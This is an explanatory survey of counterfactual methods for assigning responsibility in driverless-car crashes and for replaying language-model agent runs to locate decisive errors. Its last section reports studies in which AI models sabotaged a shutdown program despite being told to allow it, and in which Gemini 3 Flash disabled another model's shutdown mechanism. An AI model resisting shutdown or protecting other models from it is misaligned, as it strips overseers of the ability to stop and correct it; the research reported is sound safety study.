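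*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) tests for intention with a different counterfactual, in which the outcome is guaranteed whatever the agent does. If the agent would then choose another policy, it was acting at least partly to bring the outcome about. In the last example, the car that is only trying to save time would drive just as fast if the collision were certain, so by this test it did not intend to hit her.

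*The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that this behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's expected utility if the agent chooses optimally. The proof also needs a rule about which policy the agent picks when two are equally good. A badly trained car doesn't choose optimally, so the result doesn't solve the problem of telling incompetence from intent.

### The model and the other agents in it

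The scores also depend on a correct model of everything that matters to the accident. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that such models are often unavailable, though they hope better simulators will help. An error in the model can change the scores greatly. If the model overestimates how well the brakes work on ice, P_min will be too low, and the accident will look more avoidable than it was.

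The investigator also has to express the agent's policy in terms of the model's states and actions. If the agent is a neural network that reacts to camera images, the investigator would need to translate it into a policy that assigns an action to each state, at least for the states that matter. If the network reacts to something the model leaves out, such as the colour of the truck, the translated policy will omit that reaction.

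Policies that use memory or chance can be analysed in principle, but they take more work. If a policy can be in any of m memory states, calculating P_π takes about m times as much computation. If it acts at random with unknown probabilities, the investigator has to estimate them from repeated samples. For large models, she could also estimate the accident probabilities from simulated runs, which takes less computation than calculating them exactly but is less precise.

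Finally, the model has only one agent. Suppose two driverless cars collide at an intersection, and either could have prevented the crash by waiting. An analysis of either car treats the other's behaviour as given and finds that the car being analysed could have avoided the crash. Both cars may have low quotients, but the quotients don't determine how to divide responsibility between them. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave open what to do when a group of agents should answer for an outcome that none of them intended.

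## Judging road crashes against a reference driver

Calculating an intention quotient requires a model that yields the safest and the most dangerous policy, and nobody has one for most public roads. After a real crash, companies and regulators usually compare the vehicle with a reference driver, a computer model of how a competent human driver would respond. They count the crash as preventable if the model avoids it from the same starting point.

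### Putting a model driver in the vehicle's place

An investigator re-runs the crash as follows:

1. She works out where everyone was at each moment from the vehicle's log, video, police reports and marks on the road.
2. She chooses a starting moment, usually when the hazard came into view.
3. She puts the model driver in the vehicle, at the position and speed it had at that moment.
4. She runs the simulation forward. Other road users repeat their recorded movements, or follow models of their own if they would have had time to react.
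5. She notes whether there is a collision and, if so, how fast the vehicle is moving.

*A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles' Riskiness* (Zanardi, Censi and colleagues, 2023) reports that Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from detailed police reports and simulated its own car in the different roles. Waymo later added a model of a human driver for comparison, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). This driver is never drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone, so it sets a higher standard than the average motorist.

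NIEON's reaction time starts when the scene begins to contradict what an attentive driver would expect, and it is shorter for a sudden, clear hazard than for one that develops slowly. In 2022, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported that NIEON avoided 62.5% of the fatal crashes in which the simulated vehicle had to respond to someone else's mistake, while Waymo's software avoided 75%.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, defines a collision as preventable if a competent driver with fixed reaction times would have avoided it. When another vehicle cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

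Suppose a vehicle cuts in while travelling 10 m/s slower than the car behind. The model driver closes about 21 metres of the gap before matching its speed: 11.5 metres before braking, 5.5 metres while the braking builds up and 3.9 metres at full braking. A collision is therefore preventable if the vehicle cuts in 25 metres ahead, but not if it cuts in 15 metres ahead. If the driver needed no time to recognise the risk, 17 metres would be enough, so changing the model's reaction time by a fraction of a second can change the verdict.

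Both models take over at the vehicle's actual speed, so comparing the vehicle with them tests how well it responded, but not whether it should have been going that fast.

### The probability that a lower speed would have prevented a crash

Gary Davis, a traffic engineer at the University of Minnesota, examined the role of speed in pedestrian crashes in *Bayesian Reconstruction of Traffic Accidents* (2003). Physical evidence rarely fixes a vehicle's speed exactly, so Davis starts with a range of plausible values for the speed, the driver's reaction time, the braking and the distance to the pedestrian, and uses evidence such as skid marks to update their probabilities. He then sets the speed to the legal limit, keeps the other inferred values and calculates whether the vehicle would still have hit the pedestrian. These are Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction.

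Here is an invented example with only three possible reconstructions. The speed limit is 10 m/s, the car braked at 7 m/s², and its skid marks show that it braked for 4 metres before hitting the pedestrian.

| Speed (m/s) | Reaction time (s) | Distance when she stepped out (m) | Distance needed to stop from 10 m/s (m) | Probability given the evidence | Collision at the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
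| 14 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 17.1 | 0.5 | No |
| 13 | 1.5 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 0.2 | No |
| 11 | 1.0 | 15.0 | 17.1 | 0.3 | Yes |

The probability that driving at the limit would have prevented the crash is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. An investigator who used only the most likely reconstruction would have concluded that driving at the limit would certainly have prevented it.

The example assumes that the pedestrian would have stepped out at the same distance from the slower car. But a car that had been slower for the previous minute would have reached her later, when she might already have crossed. It would then have avoided her because of timing, which is no evidence of whether its speed was safe. An investigator who wants to judge the speed should keep the distance fixed, as in the table.

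### The collision near a Santa Monica school

Just before the Santa Monica collision of 23 January 2026, the driverless Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school, turned left at a stop sign and drove up 24th Street. Five vehicles were lined up in the opposite lane. According to the NTSB, which had video from the car and from a school camera, the nine-year-old got out of the fifth vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked and mentions other children and a crossing guard nearby.

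Waymo says its car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The difference matters to the child because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no speed at contact, so the lower figure is Waymo's own. Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, also lists 6 mph.

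Waymo's statement doesn't include the response times behind the comparison, but the speeds allow a rough estimate of the difference between them. If the car and the human driver both braked at a constant 8 m/s², the human must have started braking about a quarter of a second later.

The same speeds can be used to estimate how slowly the car would have had to be travelling to stop before reaching the child. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever the starting speed. Here it fell by 17² − 6² = 253, so a car that started braking at the same point would have stopped in time from any speed below √253, or about 15.9 mph. If there was a delay before braking, the threshold is slightly higher, because a slower car also covers less ground during the delay. A car travelling at 15 mph would therefore probably have stopped in time, provided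 that the child appeared at the same distance and the brakes worked equally well.

Suppose the car started braking 0.3 seconds after she appeared, which implies that she appeared about 5.4 metres ahead. The slower-reacting human would have stopped in time from 13 mph, so a cautious person could have avoided a collision that the car, with its faster reactions, did not avoid at 17 mph. The driver in UN Regulation 157, whose timings are for motorway cut-ins, would have travelled 8.7 metres before braking and hit her at the full 17 mph.

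#### The speed before the child appeared

The collision happened in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15-mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier, since it was doing 17 mph when the child crossed. This is possible but uncertain. If the car was 6 metres past the 15-mph zone when she appeared, a gentle acceleration of about 1 m/s² over that distance would have taken it from 15 to 17 mph. A record of its speed along the whole street would show whether it had been speeding.

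Obeying the speed limit also wouldn't show that the car was cautious enough. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's software is meant to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether it keeps to posted limits, and what the car did after the impact.

Neither federal investigation has published a conclusion. In its account of 3 March 2026, the NTSB says it has yet to determine the probable cause. On 9 November NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into whether a software fix had stopped Waymo cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentions the January investigation but reports no outcome.

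### Koopman's objection

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that models like NIEON start the comparison too late. They measure the response to a child who has already appeared, whereas a careful driver would have slowed down on seeing the queue, the school and the other children. He considers a child stepping out from between vehicles a normal event at school dropoff.

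As in the earlier braking example, the verdict depends on when the comparison starts. Waymo's car did better than the model driver once the child was visible, but if the comparison starts at the corner, the calculation above suggests that driving slightly slower would have prevented the collision.

One reply is that nobody has defined the careful driver precisely enough to simulate. After a crash, anyone can easily name a speed that would have prevented it, but almost any driver could fail a standard chosen in hindsight. NIEON is at least the same standard for every crash. Before the NTSB's figures came out, Koopman contrasted the careful driver with a robot that "obliviously drives at the posted speed limit". The figures weaken that part of his case, because this car was doing 17 mph where the limit was 25, although it may still have been speeding up after a recent turn at a stop sign.

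Crash statistics provide a stronger reply, because a car that reacted quickly but approached hazards carelessly would still have many collisions. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports on an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of crashes that police would normally attend in four US cities. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer that caused an injury. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, where inconsistent police reporting may have affected the figure.

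These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars drive more safely than people overall, but they don't show how the cars behave outside schools at drop-off time. Koopman says that the available data suggest they are perhaps ten times worse than people around school buses. The cars could be safer on average and still have a serious weakness in one setting, especially if they drive few of their miles there. To answer him, Waymo would have to show how its cars adjust their speed near schools when no child steps into the road.

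#### The Zoox door collision

Six days before the Santa Monica crash, a Zoox robotaxi hit the opening door of a parked car, perhaps slightly injuring the driver's hand. Zoox said that the driver had opened the door suddenly, that the robotaxi had detected it and tried to avoid it, and that contact was unavoidable.

Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have expected the door to open. Someone who had just seen the car being parked, or could see a person in the driver's seat, might have slowed down or moved to the left side of the lane. Zoox hasn't released video, so outsiders can't tell whether there were any such signs. Even if its claim is correct when judged from the moment the door began to move, it could be wrong when judged from five seconds earlier.

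### Testing caution on drives without a crash

Zanardi and colleagues propose a counterfactual safety margin that could help measure the caution Koopman has in mind. They take a recording of an ordinary drive and replay it in simulation while another road user misbehaves by an adjustable amount, λ. The margin is the smallest λ at which the probability of a collision exceeds a chosen threshold, ε.

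Suppose a robotaxi brakes, and the investigator varies how long the driver behind it looks away. If a collision becomes likely once the driver looks away for 1.5 seconds, the margin is 1.5 seconds. The margin might have been 2.5 seconds if the taxi had braked earlier and more gently. Other variations make drivers react more slowly, fail to see the vehicle until it is close, or ignore a stop sign with some probability.

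An investigator could apply the same idea to a school street by varying how close to the car a child steps out. With the 0.3-second delay and 8 m/s² braking assumed above, a car at 17 mph can stop for a child who appears 5.9 metres ahead, and a car at 13 mph can stop for one 3.9 metres ahead. She could measure this stopping distance on every drive past the school, without waiting for a collision.

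An insurer or regulator can use the method without the vehicle's software. They can get a lower bound on the margin by assuming that the vehicle doesn't react at all, and an upper bound by working out its best possible reaction. In Zanardi and colleagues' experiments, deliberately making a driving policy worse reduced its margin. Margins did not change markedly from slow to fast roads, but collisions on fast roads were more severe.

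The margin also depends on the street, so a low value may reflect heavy traffic or bad local driving more than a poor policy. To compare two companies fairly, an investigator would need recordings from similar roads. She would also have to decide which kinds of misbehaviour to simulate and how much weight to give each, which Zanardi and colleagues suggest basing on insurance claims.

### When several parties could have prevented the crash

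Like the intention quotient, a comparison with a reference driver covers one vehicle at a time and can't be used to divide responsibility among several.

Lawyers often start with the "but for" test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without that act. In the earlier example of two cars colliding at an intersection, either car could have prevented the crash by waiting, so each car's failure to wait counts as a cause under this test.

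The test fails when either of two acts would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose two illegally parked trucks each hide a child from an approaching car, and the car hits her. If either truck had been absent, the other would still have hidden her, so neither truck driver's parking passes the test. Yet she was hidden only because the trucks were parked there. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

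#### Shapley values

In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoid this result by changing the behaviour of groups as well as individuals. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the people who produced it together. At each step of the recorded run, they let a group Y take its safest actions while everyone else acts as recorded. From the next step on, everyone cooperates to avoid a collision. The resulting collision probability, summed over all the steps, is u(Y).

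The agents then join the group one at a time. Agent i's contribution is the change in u when it joins, u(Y ∪ {i}) − u(Y), averaged over every order in which the agents could join. Its degree of responsibility is its share of the total:

ψᵢ = φᵢ / Σφⱼ,

where φᵢ is its average contribution. The shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

The table applies this to two cars, A and B, with a single decisive step. The first four rows give the collision probability.

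| Who acts safely | Either car can prevent the crash | Both cars must change | Unequal influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responsibility of A and B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.3 |

In the last column, if A joins first, A lowers the probability by 0.8 and B lowers it by the remaining 0.2. If B joins first, B lowers it by 0.4 and A by 0.6. A's average is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7 and B's is 0.3.

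The middle column has the same structure as the case of the two parked trucks. Under the "but for" test, neither party is responsible, while the Shapley calculation assigns each of them half the responsibility. The Shapley calculation also gives equal halves in the first column, where either car could have prevented the crash alone. Since the shares don't distinguish the two cases, an investigator should report the collision probabilities too.

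#### Three reconstructed crashes

Niu and colleagues used NHTSA records to rebuild three crashes in CARLA, a driving simulator. They divided each road into 8 to 12 cells, each one vehicle long and one lane wide, and let the vehicles move forward, move diagonally or stop.

| Crash | Degree of responsibility | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One of two cars driving side by side hits a stationary pedestrian | 1 for that car, 0 for the other | 3.00 |
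| A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle while a third vehicle is nearby | 0.5 each for the car and the motorcycle, 0 for the third vehicle | 88.49 |
| An SUV leaving a gas station merges into a truck | 1 for the SUV, 0 for the truck | 1.55 |

The scores depend heavily on the actions available in the model. The truck scores 0 because its only option in the model is to continue in its lane. If it could have braked, it might have shared the responsibility. In the first crash, the modeled car can always stop within one step, with no reaction time or braking distance, so the crash would have counted as avoidable even if a real car could not have stopped.

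Niu and colleagues' explanation of the U-turn crash doesn't make clear whether one vehicle could have avoided it alone or both had to act. A score of half each is consistent with either possibility. Traffic law may also treat a driver who turns across a lane differently from a motorcyclist who stays in it. Niu and colleagues don't include such rules in the score but suggest adding them in later work.

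The third vehicle made the U-turn crash far slower to analyse, because the number of groups and combined states grows exponentially with the number of agents. To save time, Niu and colleagues suggest first excluding anyone who could not have lowered the collision probability by at least a set amount by acting differently alone. But this brings back the "but for" test, which would exclude both drivers in the two-truck case, the error that the Shapley value was supposed to prevent.

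#### Room to manoeuvre

A driver can also contribute to a crash by leaving someone else with few safe options. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, measure this by counting the moves that an agent can make without a collision. They compare what agent i did with an expected move, such as staying put or keeping up with traffic. If agent j would have had n₀ safe moves after i's expected move and has n after its actual one, i's influence on j is

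(n₀ − n) / n₀,

limited to values between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means that i left j with no safe move, and a negative value means that i gave j more room.

In one of their examples, two agents stand in a lane. If the agent on the left stays put, as expected, the agent on the right has six safe moves. If the left agent moves one cell towards the right agent, five safe moves remain, so the influence is 1/6, or about 0.17. If the left agent moves away, the right agent has seven safe moves and the influence is about −0.17.

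The choice of expected move can change the result. If traffic is supposed to move one cell to the right, the agent that moved right did what it should, and its influence falls from 0.17 to 0. The measure therefore needs a prior judgement about normal driving, much as Koopman's objection does. It also counts moves without weighting them by how likely anyone was to need them, so it doesn't estimate the probability of a crash.

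Overdetermination is a problem here too. If two cars block the same escape route, moving either one to its expected position leaves the route blocked, so both have an influence of 0. George and colleagues also calculate a second figure that does reveal the problem. They divide the number of safe moves an agent has by the number it would have if all the others had made their expected moves. A low value shows that the others together restricted the agent, but not how much each contributed.

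Sometimes an investigator first has to find out whether one driver's decision affected another's. *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (Howard and Kunze, 2023) presents a way to do this by simulating alternative decisions. Howard and Kunze tested the method on 3,396 scenes from real traffic, each with one car following another and a third driving independently. It identified the links between drivers significantly better than methods that look only for patterns in the recorded movements.

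### How people assign responsibility in shared driving

*Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg) compared counterfactual calculations with people's judgements. In the study, 50 online participants watched simulated commutes in which a person and an AI system shared control of a car and failed to reach work on time. The person knew about road closures and the AI knew about congestion, but neither knew about accidents in advance. At some point the AI asked the person which of them should drive the rest of the way.

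The 16 commutes formed eight pairs. In each pair, the car took the same route and the person made the same choice, but a small change elsewhere on the map determined whether the other choice would have got them to work on time. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how responsible the person and the AI were for the delay.

The model of the person's responsibility uses the probability that the other choice would have succeeded and how much an observer would have expected the person to make that choice. It predicted participants' ratings of the person well. Their ratings of the AI depended more simply on how much it had actually contributed to the outcome. Participants apparently considered what could have happened when they judged the person, but not when they judged the AI.

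The difference may come from the roles rather than from one of the drivers being a machine. The AI assisted and only the person could decide who drove, so the counterfactual question naturally concerned the person's choice. A study could separate the two explanations by giving the AI the final decision. The participants also judged late arrivals, and people may assign responsibility differently when someone has been hurt.

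## Comparing and replaying runs of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses each action, such as opening a file, searching the web or sending an email. The model reads its instructions and the record of the run so far before each choice. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the record, and then the model chooses again. Nobody knows the transition probabilities for such an agent and its surroundings, so an investigator can't calculate the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve. But the run takes place on computers, so she can often go back to a point in the middle, change something and rerun the agent from there, which is impossible after a crash on a public road.

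### Restoring a run at one step

Suppose an online shop's agent has to compensate a customer for several late deliveries. At step 12 it opens an outdated refund policy, and at step 30 it refunds the wrong amount. To find out whether the outdated policy led to the wrong refund, the investigator replays the run:

1. She restores everything as it was just before step 12, including the shop's files and databases, the agent's tools and the conversation that the model had read so far.
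2. She replaces the agent's action with another one, such as opening the current policy.
3. She lets the same agent continue on its own, with the same model and settings.
4. She checks the final refunds in the same way as in the original run.

She has to work on a copy of the shop's systems, or the replay would send the customer a second refund.

If nobody saved a snapshot at step 12, she can rebuild the state from the log. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymTrace, which restarts the agent and intercepts each request to the model or a tool. SymTrace returns the recorded answer if the request matches the log, and stops the replay if it doesn't. From the chosen step onwards, requests go to the real model and tools.

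A restored state can easily be missing something. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested snapshots of an environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed rule chose the actions instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the restoration. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

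The snapshots didn't record how far the program had got in its sequence of random numbers, so the copies all had the same tool failures, which differed from those in the original run. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, all 24 states matched the original run. An investigator would have missed the error if she had compared the copies only with each other, or if she had looked only at the final results, which were the same in every case.

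### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success. If a run contains several such mistakes, they choose the earliest. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τₜ be the run after a correction at step t. The decisive error is then at the earliest step t for which

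Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0.

The result depends on how the run continues after the correction. Zhang, Yin and colleagues assume that all later actions will be correct, which makes their definition similar to that of an avoidable failure. In a replay, the same agent continues and may go wrong again. Suppose the shop's agent opens the outdated policy at step 12 and confuses two customers at step 20, and either mistake alone would spoil the refund. If all later actions are assumed correct, the decisive error is at step 12. But if the agent repeats its other mistake in every replay, correcting either step alone doesn't save the refund, so the run has no decisive error. The "but for" test had the same problem in the case of the two illegally parked trucks.

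Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark from failures of 127 multi-agent language-model systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours reading the logs and marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in 184 failures. They were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. The labels therefore record the experts' opinion of what a correction would have done, which no replay confirmed.

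Language models did badly at reproducing the labels. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step 14.2%. In the automatically generated systems, whose logs have at most ten steps, a random guess finds the labelled step 19% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o found it only about 13% of the time when it read the whole log at once. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero.

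#### Labels from replays

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) labels failed runs without human experts. A language model that can see the correct answer proposes a small correction at the first step, and the program simulates the rest of the run. If the run still fails, the program tries the second step, and so on until a run succeeds. The program also corrupts a random step in each successful run and keeps the run if it then fails. Together, these methods produced over 2,000 labelled failures from six systems and six sets of tasks.

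They used the data to train a small model, AgenTracer-8B, to find the decisive step from the log alone. Without being given the correct answer, it matched the experts' label in 20.7% of the hand-crafted Who&When logs and 37.3% of the automatically generated ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, scored 19.0% and 38.8%. The 1.7-point difference on the hand-crafted logs amounts to a single log. AgenTracer-8B did better on new runs from its own dataset, finding the step in 57.6% of the mathematics failures, against Claude Sonnet 4's 46.0%.

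The search for the earliest successful correction can label the wrong step, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input, so a replay can succeed by luck. Suppose the decisive error is at step 8, and any replay has a 10% chance of succeeding even if the correction makes no difference. The program tries seven useless corrections before it reaches step 8, and the probability that at least one of those replays succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52.

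Corrupted runs have the same problem in reverse, because a successful run may fail when repeated even if nothing is changed. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each without changes, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. Their systems and tasks were different, so the rate may not carry over, but the result shows that a single failure after a corrupted step is weak evidence that the corruption caused it.

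### Replaying the original action

The remedy is to replay the run many times both with and without the correction. Suppose the investigator replays the shop's run 20 times with the current policy at step 12 and 20 times with the agent's original action. The refund is right in 14 of the corrected replays (0.70) and 3 of the unchanged ones (0.15), so the correction raises the success rate by an estimated 0.55.

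A rough 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20) ≈ 0.13,

which gives an interval from 0.30 to 0.80. The correction almost certainly helps, though its effect could be modest or very large.

The original failure alone could not show that the outdated policy mattered, because it is a single run and even an agent that gives the right refund 70% of the time fails in three runs out of ten. If 12 of the 20 unchanged replays had succeeded instead of 3, the difference would be only 0.10, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.39. The 14 successful corrections would then be no evidence that the policy mattered.

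The probability that the correction would have saved the original run is different from the effect of 0.55. If the rates are exact, the bounds on counterfactuals given earlier put that probability between (0.70 − 0.15) / 0.85, or about 0.65, and 0.70 / 0.85, or about 0.82.

Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, ran both kinds of replay on 100 runs in each of seven settings, half failures and half successes. They used a language model to find local errors, restored the run at each one and continued with either the original step or a correction. The table shows how often the failed runs then succeeded, and how often the successful runs succeeded again without changes. MathChat, ChatDev, MetaGPT, Magentic-One and MrlX are multi-agent systems, and the other names are sets of tasks.

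| System and tasks | Failures that succeed unchanged (%) | Failures that succeed when corrected (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) | Successes that succeed again unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0 | 47.2 | 46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) | 98.0 |
| MathChat, MMLU | 1.0 | 42.0 | 41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) | 100.0 |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0 | 35.8 | 27.8 (15.8 to 39.9) | 96.3 |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0 | 51.0 | 23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) | 82.0 |
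| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1 | 49.4 | 7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) | 89.3 |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7 | 7.6 | 4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) | 36.7 |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5 | 5.8 | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) | 40.2 |

In the fifth row, corrected replays succeeded on about half of the failed cases, but unchanged replays succeeded on 42%, so the corrections may have added little. Corrections clearly helped in the first four settings. But MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections. On such short tasks, a correction may come close to supplying the answer, so part of the gain may reflect help from another model.

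The last two rows come from long web tasks, where most successful runs failed when replayed unchanged. An investigator who removed a suspicious step from one of these runs and saw the replay fail would have learned almost nothing about that step.

A replay can also succeed for the wrong reason. In one of Luan and colleagues' tasks, agents had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years, but they could not extract the weather data from the web pages. On one full rerun, the system gave the accepted answer of 30% but said it was relying on general historical patterns. The check counted this as a success, although the fault that had caused the original failure remained.

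### Judging a diagnosis by what it repairs

Investigators who can replay a run don't need an expert's label to judge a diagnosis. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) gave 13 leading models the logs of 62 failed runs from a simulated shop, averaging 66 steps each. Each model had to name one step and one replacement action. Canale and Soulis then restored the run at that step, checked that every earlier result matched the log exactly, and let the original agent continue five times with the replacement and five times with its own action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

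The highest-scoring model, xAI's Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, with an interval from 40 to 63. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model in any replay.

One run shows why the unchanged replays have to start from the same step as the corrected ones. The agent issued a series of refunds and then sent the customer an email that lacked required details. The models proposed different repairs, three of which appear in the table.

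| Step | Replacement | Succeeded with the replacement | Succeeded unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 43 | Send a more complete email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Replaying from step 42 lets the agent write the email at step 43 again, which may be why three of the unchanged replays succeeded. Replaying step 43 unchanged sends the same faulty email. Five replays are also very few for judging a single run. If five replays are corrected, five are unchanged, and three of the ten succeed, all three successes will be among the corrected replays about one time in twelve even when the replacement makes no difference.

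Replays have also cast doubt on labels that come from reading logs. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares the success rates of replays from just before and just after each step that a judge had marked as the error. For 107 of 162 such labels, on 47 runs, the measured success rate did not fall, and for only 9 did it fall by 0.2 or more. Noise can hide a small drop, but most of the marked steps can't have been where the run lost its chance of success. Judges tended to mark the step where the agent stated a wrong idea or acted on it, but the chance of success had usually fallen earlier.

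Some runs may have no single decisive step. About two-thirds of those labels belonged to runs in which the chance of success fell gradually instead of dropping sharply at one point. If ten small errors each lower the chance of success by 0.08, the run is very likely to fail, but correcting any one error would barely help.

Scores based on labels can be misleading in another way. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step matches the label in 67% to 96% of failures in three sets of runs. The agents in these runs often fail by leaving something out, and the labels mark the point where they give up. The same shortcut did badly in Canale and Soulis's experiment, where OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points when it was forced to change the last step.

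#### Repair in hindsight

A model that reviews the log of a failed run has access to the outcome, which the agent lacked when it acted. Canale and Soulis measured the effect of this difference by having models also monitor the same runs step by step, without access to the outcome. The monitoring model could replace one irreversible action per run, such as a refund, before the agent took it. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when reviewing finished runs and 30.6 when monitoring them live. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two conditions.

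When GPT-6.1 Sol watched an agent live, it tended to intervene early, usually by making the agent read something, and the agent could still make its mistake later. When it repaired a run in hindsight, it intervened closer to the mistake. A successful repair therefore shows that a better action existed, but not that anyone watching live would have known to choose it.

### Changing the instructions to test an explanation

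An investigator can also test an explanation of an agent's behaviour by keeping the task the same and changing what the agent is told. In the best-known example, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a simple task and told them that their machine might shut down before they finished. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that three OpenAI models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown program, even when told "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every test that included this instruction.

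One explanation is that the models have something like a drive for self-preservation. Another is that they had conflicting instructions, to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, with no indication of which took priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) tested the second explanation in Palisade's environment. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning suggested that it resisted because it took the task to be its main goal. When the instructions explicitly gave priority to complying with the shutdown, the resistance stopped.

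Palisade tried a similar clarification on more models, with a different result. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade told the models in one version that they must allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and that this instruction outranked all others. Resistance mostly fell but did not disappear. Ambiguity therefore explains some of the resistance, but not all of it in every model.

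*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a later Palisade paper, reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. The ambiguity explanation doesn't predict this difference, because the words are equally clear in both places. The number of trials also matters, because a model that never resists in 100 trials could still resist in up to about 3% of runs.

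Even a clarification that completely removes the resistance doesn't prove that ambiguity caused it. One commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* points out that a model might treat avoiding shutdown as useful for its goals, but not as important enough to override an explicit order, and would therefore also stop resisting once the order was clear. Another commenter replies that the case gives little extra evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation, as opposed to a goal of finishing the current task.

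A different comparison could help decide between these views. The investigator could leave the instructions ambiguous but tell the model to expect the shutdown after it finishes the task. A model that resists shutdown only to finish the task would then have no reason to interfere, while one that tries to avoid shutdown in general still would.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes two further studies that seem to conflict. A Google DeepMind team found that scheming or sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal. The team added that businesses almost never stress this in their prompts. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz didn't stress it either, yet in 99.7% of trials Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had cooperated with before.

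The studies differ in their wording and in whether the model's own survival or another model's is at stake. To find out whether the wording matters in both, researchers would have to add it to the Berkeley–Santa Cruz scenario and change nothing else.

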